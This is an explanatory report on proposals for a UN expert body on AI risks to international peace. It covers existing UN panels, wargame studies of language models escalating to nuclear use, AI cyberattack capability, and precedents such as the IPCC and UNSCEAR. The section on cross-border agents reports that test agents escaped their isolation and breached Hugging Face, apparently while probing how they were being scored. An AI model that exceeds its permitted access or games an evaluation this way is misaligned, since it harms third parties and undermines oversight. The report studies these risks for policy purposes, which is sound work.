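# A UN advisory body on AI risks to peace, and a US–China forum on AI

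## What has been proposed and what the UN already has

A UN advisory body is a group of experts whom the United Nations appoints to study a subject and report on it to governments. Such bodies already assess the science of climate change and the effects of radiation, and since 2025 the UN has also had a general scientific panel on artificial intelligence (AI). Officials and analysts have suggested versions of a narrower body that would assess the risks AI poses to international peace and security. This body, called "the proposed body" here, does not yet exist. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, agreed in September 2026 to hold their own government talks on AI.

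### What an advisory body can do

The Secretary-General, the General Assembly or the Security Council could create the proposed body. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can convene experts on his own authority. António Guterres has held the post for ten years, and his term ends on 31 December, according to Cyprus Mail's *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). The General Assembly gives each of the 193 member states one vote, and the resolutions it addresses to states are recommendations. The Security Council has 15 members and is responsible for peace and security. It can bind states, but each of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto its decisions.

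A UN advisory group's authority depends partly on which organ creates it. A Secretary-General can set up a group within months and pick the members himself, but it carries only his authority and lasts only as long as he and his donors support it. A General Assembly resolution gives a group a mandate from governments, but they bargain over the wording. The Security Council can also set up expert groups, as it does to monitor sanctions, but such a group would answer to an organ in which the United States, China and Russia all hold vetoes.

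Whoever creates it, an advisory body can assess evidence, give warnings and make recommendations. It cannot inspect a laboratory, forbid a weapon or punish a government unless states grant it those powers in a treaty or through a binding Security Council decision. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter nuclear sites because governments signed agreements to let them in, but no such agreement exists for AI. Experts can give a shared account of the facts to governments that distrust each other's accounts. Guterres made that case for the existing panel in November 2026, telling the Security Council that it gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

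### The Advisory Body and its two reports

Guterres proposed a UN expert group on AI in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to the group's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023). On 18 July 2023 the Security Council met to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security, its first meeting on the risks of AI. The meeting is listed in the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. At the meeting, Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI and announced that he would convene experts to set out the options by the end of the year. He based his case on the speed of technological change, and in December 2024 he reminded the Council of his warning that technology would "never move in the future as slowly as today", in a speech published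 by the United Nations as *Secretary-General Tells Security Council That ‘AI’ Must Never Equal ‘Advancing Inequality’*.

In October 2023 he appointed the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body). The UN had planned for up to 32 experts, according to its web page *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. Later sources give either 38 or 39 members. The terms of reference provide for 38 members and "a member Secretary", and the interim report lists 39 names. Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika of Google chaired the group. Its members included Mira Murati, then at OpenAI, and two Chinese scholars, Yi Zeng and Zhang Linghan. All members served in a personal capacity, so their signatures did not commit any company or government.

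In its interim report of December 2023 the UN AI Advisory Body put off the question of which institutions to build and listed seven functions that some institution, or a network of them, would have to perform:

1. assess regularly where AI is heading and what it implies;
2. make the various national and regional rules work together, under a framework that the UN's members endorse;
3. develop and harmonise standards and methods of managing risk;
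4. help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit;
5. promote cooperation on talent, computing power, data and openly shared models;
6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency response;
7. secure compliance and accountability, possibly through binding rules.

The members dealt with peace most directly when they discussed monitoring and emergency response. They wrote that AI could lower the barriers to weapons of mass destruction and make attacks on critical infrastructure more likely, and that nobody could rule out a "rogue AI escaping control". They cited the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's work on disease outbreaks as models for reporting. They estimated that a scientific assessment might take six to twelve months to set up, and that a collective emergency capacity, including "off-switches", might take 36 months. Three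 years have passed, and the UN has no such emergency capacity.

The proposed body would study weapons, cyberattacks and runaway systems, which are the subject of that emergency function. It would have only the powers of the much milder assessment function, so it would report on these dangers but not act on them. The members had already partly suggested this when they proposed a research observatory whose topics would include "peace and security, and geopolitical stability".

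The US government, then under President Biden, objected even to the mild version, calling any new panel or fund premature in its written response to the interim report. It argued that the UN's climate panel succeeded because evidence and a degree of consensus existed before the panel did, whereas AI researchers disagree about what would even count as evidence for claims about future systems. A UN panel on AI, it said, would therefore convey "the particular intuitions of the selected experts". This is a serious objection to a body that forecasts what AI will become, but it has less force against one that collects and explains incidents that have already happened.

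The final report followed in September 2024 under the same title, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The terms of reference had invited the members to design a new international agency, and some of the organisations they consulted wanted one with "muscle and teeth". They declined. The case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", they wrote, and governments had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. They added that the calculation might change if the risks became more acute. Their seven recommendations were lighter:

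- an international scientific panel on AI;
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments, companies and civil society;
- an exchange for technical standards;
- a network of centres to train people and share computing power;
- a global fund for countries that cannot afford either;
- a framework for the data used to train AI systems;
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

None of the seven is specifically about armed forces, and the members wanted the AI office to concentrate on civilian uses. Yet in a poll the UN ran for the same report in May 2024, 75 per cent of 348 AI experts in 68 countries were concerned or very concerned about states using AI in armed conflict, while fewer than half felt that way about unintended harms. (The UN drew its invitations largely from its own and the members' networks, so the poll mostly reflects opinion within those networks.) The members confined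 their advice on war to a single box, where they urged states to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and suggested that "advisory boards" could provide independent expert scrutiny of military AI. They did not specify whether the boards would be national or international, or who would appoint them.

### What governments adopted

Governments took up two of the seven recommendations, the panel and the dialogue, according to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025). On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact, member states decided to create both and left the details for later.

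Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details, which lasted well into 2025. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. It established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), with 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a meeting open to all member states.

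The panel and the Global Dialogue are both more limited than the Advisory Body proposed. The Advisory Body wanted the panel to issue an annual report, quarterly digests, and ad hoc reports whenever new risks emerged. The resolution provides for one annual summary report, which contains thematic briefs and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Advisory Body also wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and to let governments share information about serious AI incidents. Instead, it meets once a year for up to two days, and its list of topics does not include incidents. The omitted provisions would have mattered most for a body meant to warn governments about threats to peace.

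Two of the remaining recommendations have progressed slightly. According to the Emirati news agency WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), the UN-supported network for AI training had 27 centres in five regions, and Guterres was still proposing the fund.

### The non-military limit

Much of the argument for a further body depends on a clause in the preamble of resolution 79/325, where the General Assembly noted that the activities of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain" and exclude any AI meant for military use.

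The negotiators tightened this wording over successive drafts. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June 2025, the phrase described only the Compact, whose commitments and actions were "to be undertaken in the non-military domain", so the Compact has the same limit. The draft of 24 June applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI. By 17 July the draft had the final wording, which replaces "focuses on" with "limited to" and applies the limit to everything the two bodies do. The Advisory Body had imagined a looser limit, since it had named the UN's disarmament office among the agencies that might contribute to the dialogue.

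The limit is in the preamble, and the paragraph that gives the Scientific Panel its task refers to the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI without qualification. A bold chair could try to use that wording to get around the limit. But the sentence setting the limit is blunt, the governments that negotiated it would notice, and the General Assembly appoints the Panel's members. Changing the text would be safer. The Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

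The clause excludes only military AI, and civilian AI can threaten peace too, so supporters of a new body can also overstate the gap. The Scientific Panel could study a case where a criminal gang used a commercial model to shut down a neighbouring country's power grid, or where a company lost control of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools and little human supervision). It cannot study autonomous weapons, software that selects targets, or AI in the systems that command nuclear forces.

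The difficult cases lie between the two, because the same general-purpose model can write a company's software and help an army's planners. The Advisory Body called many AI technologies "inherently 're-purposable'", and Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring.

Governments also separated military from civilian AI in UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, specifying that the text "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that the Secretary-General published his first report on military AI in 2025 and that the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026. SIPRI judged that many of these conversations were still exploratory. Neither this resolution nor the civilian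 one deals with a system that crosses from one domain to the other, which is probably the best argument for a new mandate.

### Two existing efforts and one idea

The Advisory Body, the Scientific Panel and the proposed body are easy to confuse, and news reports do not always keep them apart.

| | Advisory Body | Scientific Panel | Proposed body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Secretary-General, October 2023 | General Assembly, August 2025 | None so far |
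| Status in December 2026 | Work finished | At work | An idea |
| Subject | How to govern AI internationally | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | AI's risks to international peace and security |
| Military AI | One box in the final report | Excluded | Would need to be included |

Only parts of the idea have been published. One is the Advisory Body's proposal for "advisory boards". Another is Security Council Report's (2026) recommendation for a working group, drawn from governments and outside experts, that would support the Council with analysis and information-sharing on cyber incidents and other technological threats. Guterres has made a broader and vaguer request. At a conference in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for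 AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he urged the Security Council to use the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. None of these texts sets out a standing group of experts with a mandate, members and a budget for assessing AI's dangers to peace.

The UN has also begun some of this work through UNIDIR, its disarmament research institute in Geneva. UNIDIR set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026, and in October it announced a forum on military AI, open to participants from every relevant sector. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press story, quoted the institute's head, Robin Geiss, as saying that all five major nuclear powers had contributed money. He was vague about what the forum would do. Still, a new body would be harder to justify alongside a research centre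 that covers military AI and has American, Russian and Chinese funding.

Funding a research centre commits a government to little, and the great powers disagree about whether to go further. At a Security Council briefing in September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body while China called for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). An advisory body would not regulate AI, but the United States has objected to the Scientific Panel too. An American diplomat quoted by Inquirer Plus said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence. It remains an open question whether a body on risks to peace would add anything to what the Scientific Panel and UNIDIR can already do, and whether it could work without the United States and China.

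## Which risks to peace the body would assess, and why experts are wanted

UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2025 report on military AI summarised 49 submissions, 31 of them from states (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). States feared that AI would leave less time for targeting decisions, weaken human control over the use of force, widen the technological gap between countries and cause miscalculations that unintentionally escalate conflicts. They also expected benefits, including greater precision and fewer errors than people make. More states, 73, had replied when the UN asked about autonomous weapons a year earlier, so many governments probably have no settled view of military AI in general.

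An expert body would have to go beyond such lists and work out how AI could turn a dispute into a war, and how strong the evidence is for each step. This could happen in at least six ways, and the evidence for them ranges from real incidents to argument alone.

### Faster decisions and mistaken escalation

Two rival armies could end up at war without anyone wanting it if both use software that sorts intelligence faster than their staffs can. Each would know that the other could act within minutes, and would be afraid to wait. A commander might then act on the software's assessment before anyone had checked it, and the other side might take the action as deliberate and hit back.

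Armies have already taken the first step. *Ten Challenges for the UN in 2023-2024* (2023), a briefing by the conflict-prevention organisation Crisis Group, reported that technologically sophisticated armies were using large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to improve command and control. The evidence for the later steps comes from simulations.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in a crisis. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War powers. One had better technology but weaker conventional forces than the other, whose leader took risks.

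In each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew it was an accident.

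The models escalated a great deal:

- In 95 per cent of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war. (The announcement by King's College London, Payne's university, gives 95 per cent as the share with nuclear threats, but the paper reports actual use at that rate.)
- In 76 per cent of the games a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack.
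- Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's, and in both the accident rule had pushed an already extreme choice up to the maximum.
- No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Payne could observe the opponent's response to 268 nuclear-level actions, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them. Time pressure also seemed to increase escalation. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

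These results can't be used to estimate how likely a real government is to use a nuclear weapon. No human played, and Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", with fictional states and the victory conditions of a game. The models faced no consequences outside the game, whereas a president has allies, generals, voters and a family to consider. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate a rate for any one kind of crisis, and the companies have since released newer models. The study does show that a model can look restrained in one setting and aggressive in another, which matters to any military staff that asks a model for advice.

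A larger study found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but the models chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons, nearly half of games that long would include at least one nuclear use. The format probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, since Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions with no opponent to beat.

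Their more worrying finding is that the models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and a general who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. The models also chose nuclear threats or use more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect real differences in doctrine.

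Neither study compares the models with human players, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Language is another gap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

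### Nuclear command and early warning

Early-warning systems look for missile launches, and a leader who receives a warning may have only minutes to respond. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American launch that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. AI could filter out such errors, or it could produce new ones that an officer cannot explain and feels unable to overrule. The danger grows if software produces both the warning and the list of possible responses, because it then shapes the leader's choice.

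A government might also automate on purpose. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) in which automated systems could make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. If that is right, leaders on both sides have a reason to give up some control to deter each other.

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have committed in varying terms to leaving the decision to use nuclear weapons to people. The United States and China said so jointly in 2024. These statements cover the decision to launch but do not specify how much AI may contribute to the assessment a leader reads beforehand. No public evidence shows that AI has ever caused a false nuclear alarm, so the case for concern here rests on history and argument.

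### AI-assisted targeting

Software can propose targets faster than people can check them. A mistaken strike might kill civilians. It might also kill soldiers or diplomats from a country outside the war, and that country might then join the fighting.

Armies have used such technology in combat. Crisis Group reported that Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli autonomous weapons to strong effect in Nagorno-Karabakh, and that Israel sent swarms of drones against targets in Gaza. It also warned that autonomous weapons need not contain AI, and described some of the weaponry as only "ostensibly" AI-enhanced. In April 2024, *'Lavender'*, an article in the Israeli–Palestinian magazine +972, quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that an AI system had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military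 denied using AI to identify militants, and outsiders have no way to determine which account is correct.

AI has been used in targeting, but witnesses and an army disagree about its effect on civilians. The claim that a targeting error could start a war between states at peace still rests on argument rather than observation.

### Cyberattacks that are hard to attribute

If someone shut down part of a country's power grid during a tense week, the government might not be able to tell whether a foreign army, a criminal gang or a stray AI agent did it. Under pressure to respond, it could blame its main rival and retaliate. AI makes this more likely if it lets more people carry out serious attacks, because there are then more possible suspects.

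The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives two estimates of how quickly this length is growing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI calls its set of tasks narrow and says it is unclear whether these results mark a new, faster trend.

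AISI also tested models on simulated networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten. The tests start after the attacker has entered the network, so they do not measure an entire real attack, and they do not measure attribution.

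Real attacks have begun to raise that problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Some security researchers complained that the company had published little technical evidence for outsiders to check. The espionage caused no military crisis, but it shows that a private company may be the only party with the evidence that one government uses to accuse another.

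### Forged statements in a crisis

AI can now imitate a leader's voice or face well enough to deceive officials. A forged order to mobilise, or a forged threat, could reach a foreign government when it has an hour to decide and no quick way to check. A government that expects forgeries may also ignore a genuine warning or offer.

Impersonation of this kind has happened. In July 2025 The Washington Post reported, citing a State Department cable, that someone had used AI to imitate the voice and writing of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and had contacted three foreign ministers. The Post reported no sign that the messages affected a conflict. A minister can check such a message by calling back on a known number, so the danger is greatest between governments that don't usually call each other.

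### AI agents that act across borders without orders

An AI agent might break into a foreign computer system to complete a task. The victim traces the attack to a company in a rival country and assumes that the rival's government ordered it. The government truthfully denies this, but the victim has no reason to believe the denial.

Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents that it thought it had isolated. Hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the breach. Its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scoring them. The Scientific Panel has since issued a brief on the breach.

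The agents did carry out the breach, but it caused no international dispute because both companies are American. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American company's account of what its own software had done, and a diplomatic crisis could have followed.

### The argument for an expert body

Supporters of a UN group of experts seldom set out their reasoning in full, but it comes down to four premises:

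1. governments have very unequal information about AI;
2. they distrust one another's claims about it;
3. evidence reaches most of them late;
4. an assessment that experts from rival countries had written together would narrow their disputes of fact.

Several of the paths above suggest that disputes over facts can also start or worsen a crisis. If so, such an assessment should make war by mistake less likely.

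There is good evidence that governments are unequally informed about AI. Crisis Group calls states' capacities "grossly unequal" and says that the most capable states and companies are not transparent about theirs. Britain's institute, AISI, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, while most governments have nothing comparable. Even the well-informed have incomplete information. Bruun and colleagues report that by January 2026 most major AI companies, but no Chinese ones, had signed a European Union code that directs them to assess their models for dangers such as cyber offence and loss of control. A UN group would reduce the inequality only if companies and leading governments gave it information to share. If it had to rely on published papers, it would help a small foreign ministry that cannot read them all, but the US government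 would learn very little from it.

Distrust between the powers is an argument against the proposal as well as for it. A government that doubts its rival's experts may also doubt a panel that includes them. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved three days of informal exchanges on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against, even though informal exchanges ask far less of them than a joint report would.

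The Hugging Face breach supports the premise that evidence arrives late. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI realised only on the 20th that its own agents had probably done it, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and detailed accounts came out on 26 August. In a military crisis, a week would be a very long time for even the responsible company not to know what happened. Experts who publish once a year would not help with this. AISI's estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were advancing went out of date within months, so a body on AI and peace would need to issue short reports quickly and label them as provisional.

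The fourth premise is the least certain. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a UN University researcher who worked for the Advisory Body, argued in The Global Observatory that technical consensus is a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment on protecting people from AI harms. That seems too strong, because seven nuclear-armed states promised to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons without a UN panel first agreeing on how AI behaves in a crisis. Shared facts may still make agreement easier or more precise.

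Shared evidence could narrow disputes such as whether Chinese models are more inclined to recommend nuclear threats, as an American official might suspect. When Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, two Chinese ones, GLM and DeepSeek, chose nuclear options most often, but a third, ERNIE, chose them least often. The researchers therefore declined to attribute the differences to country of origin. A Chinese official might dismiss this work because an American think tank and an American company did it. The same test would be harder to dismiss if Chinese and American scientists had designed it together.

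### Three objections

Critics can object that the most important facts are secret, and for targeting and nuclear command they are largely right. Armies are unlikely to show foreign experts how their targeting software works or how their early-warning systems handle a doubtful signal. In the dispute over Lavender, outsiders have only leaks and denials to go on. Secrecy is much less of an obstacle for cyberattacks and runaway agents, because companies often own the software and victims may want to publish what happened. Both nuclear studies used commercial models, and Jensen and colleagues released their scenarios and the models' answers. For secret systems, states could assess themselves and report to the UN, as Fournier-Tombs notes they do on epidemics and nuclear safety. She warns that such reports vary in quality and can arrive late or incomplete. Governments are also unlikely to report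 weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

A second objection is that states disagree because their interests differ, and better facts will not change those interests. The UN's long talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons support this objection. In 2025 diplomats there argued over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons, and whether the description should cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them. Bruun and colleagues conclude that these seemingly technical disagreements come from states' vested interests in how many weapons the talks should cover. A panel of scientists could not have settled them, because the dispute was over interests rather than facts. Crisis Group similarly doubts that powerful states will give up the advantages of AI or the chance to out-compete their rivals.

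Some dangers are bad for both sides. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains from a war over an attack that neither ordered, and how a government should respond to such an attack depends on the disputed fact of who ordered it. This suggests that the body would be most useful for assessing accidents, forgeries and who was responsible for an attack, and least useful for deciding which weapons to permit. Even on the questions where it is most useful, a report will not stop a government that wants a pretext for war.

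The third objection is that a panel lets governments look busy while they avoid decisions. In Geneva, for example, states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to move towards negotiating an agreement, while others replied that existing law was enough and that the Geneva group should continue its technical exchanges. An expert body on AI and peace would give those other states another place to refer the problem instead of negotiating.

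Supporters can reply that those governments were delaying anyway, and that the lack of a panel has not produced a treaty. Gowan (2023), in *The Future of Multilateralism*, argues more generally that aiming for half-measures is sometimes "smart diplomacy" when the great powers will not accept more. That is fair as long as nobody makes a report from the panel a condition for starting negotiations. A resolution creating the body could explicitly rule out such a condition.

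### Who has asked for a body on AI and peace

Guterres came closest to proposing such a body in a July 2023 policy paper, the New Agenda for Peace. The New Agenda for Peace called on countries to create a new global body under the UN "to manage AI's risks to international peace and security", in Crisis Group's summary, and to begin negotiations on rules for military AI. Managing risks is a bigger job than advising on them. That month, Guterres also recommended a new agency to oversee AI, similar to the IAEA. Crisis Group thought such suggestions were well-intentioned but unlikely to have much effect. It supported bringing the debate under the UN but did not propose an advisory body.

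Guterres's June 2025 report on military AI recommended steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject. This was a looser request than the earlier call for a body, which the report did not repeat. The informal exchanges that the General Assembly approved that December were a small step towards such a process.

An independent expert group, the Global Commission, has already worked on military AI outside the UN. A 2023 summit on the responsible military use of AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, asked it to write guidance for governments, companies and others. South Korea launched the commission's report at a Security Council meeting in September 2025. The commission had one report to write, whereas the proposed body would be permanent and would follow new incidents as they happened.

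The proposal closest in design is a "Global Commission on Military Nuclear Risks", which a different group of Guterres's advisers, the High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, suggested in April 2023. Gowan explains that military and civilian experts would sit on it together and review the "most likely pathways to nuclear use". Gowan himself wanted the UN to give states a place to start discussing how AI and nuclear weapons might combine. The board also urged governments to set deadlines for agreeing on how to manage AI, but did not suggest a similar commission for AI.

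## How earlier expert panels worked and what could be copied

Governments have often asked experts to study shared dangers, and five of those efforts are useful models for a body on AI and peace. They are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), a Cold War group of seismologists who worked out how to detect nuclear tests, a series of UN groups on cyber security, and a panel now studying the effects of nuclear war.

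| | Who chooses the experts | Evidence | Who approves the text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC (since 1988) | Governments and other organisations nominate them; the panel's elected officers select them | Mostly published research | All member governments approve the summary line by line | Governments and the UN climate talks |
| UNSCEAR (since 1955) | Each member state sends scientists | Government data and published research | The committee's scientists | General Assembly |
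| Seismologists (1976–1996) | Governments | Readings from national seismic stations | The experts, by consensus | Disarmament conference in Geneva |
| Cyber groups (2004–2021) | Governments of 15 to 25 states | Members' own knowledge and positions | The experts, by consensus | General Assembly |
| Nuclear war panel (since 2024) | Secretary-General, after an open call | Published and commissioned studies | The panel itself | General Assembly |

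### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It does no original research, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Its member governments first agree on an outline of chapters and topics. Hundreds of unpaid scientists, divided into three working groups, then review existing studies on the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways of cutting emissions. Governments and outside experts comment on the drafts.

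At the end, delegates from the 195 member states go through a summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The scientists who wrote the full report attend and can refuse a change that contradicts it. The cycle typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

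A government that has approved every line finds it hard to dispute the science later. The Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) attributes much of the IPCC reports' weight to this approval, and says that the panel's findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees. The same procedure also allows politics to influence the reports. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

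The IPCC's members met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026 and failed for the sixth time since 2024 to set a timetable for their next reports, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Many governments want the reports before a UN review of climate action in 2028. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran and four other countries wanted two of the three reports to come out in 2029, arguing that a rushed schedule would overload reviewers and governments. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive", because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take unpaid leave. Her concern is reasonable, but the delay could leave the 2028 review without the latest science.

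The United States is the IPCC's biggest funder, but its envoys skipped a session in Hangzhou in early 2025, according to Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*. President Trump ordered a full withdrawal in January 2026. If the proposed body copied the IPCC's line-by-line approval, the United States, China and Russia would each gain leverage over its timetable and wording, and any of them could still withdraw.

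### The committee on atomic radiation

UNSCEAR's starting point was closer to the situation with AI today, because the two rival powers were both causing the danger it was set up to study. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and other governments wanted to know how the tests were affecting people's health. The General Assembly created the committee in December 1955. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were among its 15 founding members.

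Each member state sends a scientist, usually with advisers. Governments supply measurements, and the committee combines them with published research. Governments also commission reports and review drafts but do not approve the reports, according to Pouget and colleagues. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes a resolution acknowledging its work.

The committee's first report, in 1958, concluded that even very small doses of radiation might cause genetic harm. The Soviet side wanted the report to call for an immediate end to nuclear tests. The committee refused, but agreed that ending the contamination from tests would benefit health. It left the decision about testing to governments, so the scientists could agree on the danger without having to agree on what to do about it.

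Historians have found that Washington supported the committee partly to deflect calls for a test ban. Critics fear that a panel on AI could be used to delay action in the same way. In 1963, however, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The committee's contribution is hard to judge, because both superpowers had resumed testing in 1961 despite having its evidence, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 probably gave their leaders a stronger reason to agree.

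UNSCEAR's lasting influence has been on technical standards. Its assessments help form the scientific basis for the IAEA's radiation safety rules, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam reaffirms ASEAN support for UN radiation scientific committee*. But in October 2026 the south-east Asian countries told the General Assembly they were worried about the committee's financial and operational difficulties.

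Pouget and colleagues think this arrangement would suit AI less well because radiation science is relatively stable, the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards, and only 31 countries sit on it. The first difference is serious for any AI panel. The other two would matter less for the proposed body, which could also keep to a narrow subject and leave rules to others.

### The seismologists who prepared for a test ban

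The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. To ban those too, governments needed a way to distinguish small explosions from earthquakes at a distance of thousands of kilometres. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which would work out how countries could pool their seismic data.

Governments on both sides of the Cold War sent their own seismologists, and the group adopted its reports by consensus. The experts designed a detection network and measured how well it worked, but they did not judge whether it was good enough for a treaty, because that was a political question.

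The seismologists' first report, in 1978, proposed a network of about 50 stations that would send readings to shared data centres. They tested the idea in three international exercises, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up their talks on a full test ban in 1980, but the seismologists kept meeting. When negotiations opened in Geneva in 1994, diplomats had a tested design to work from, and they used much of it in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

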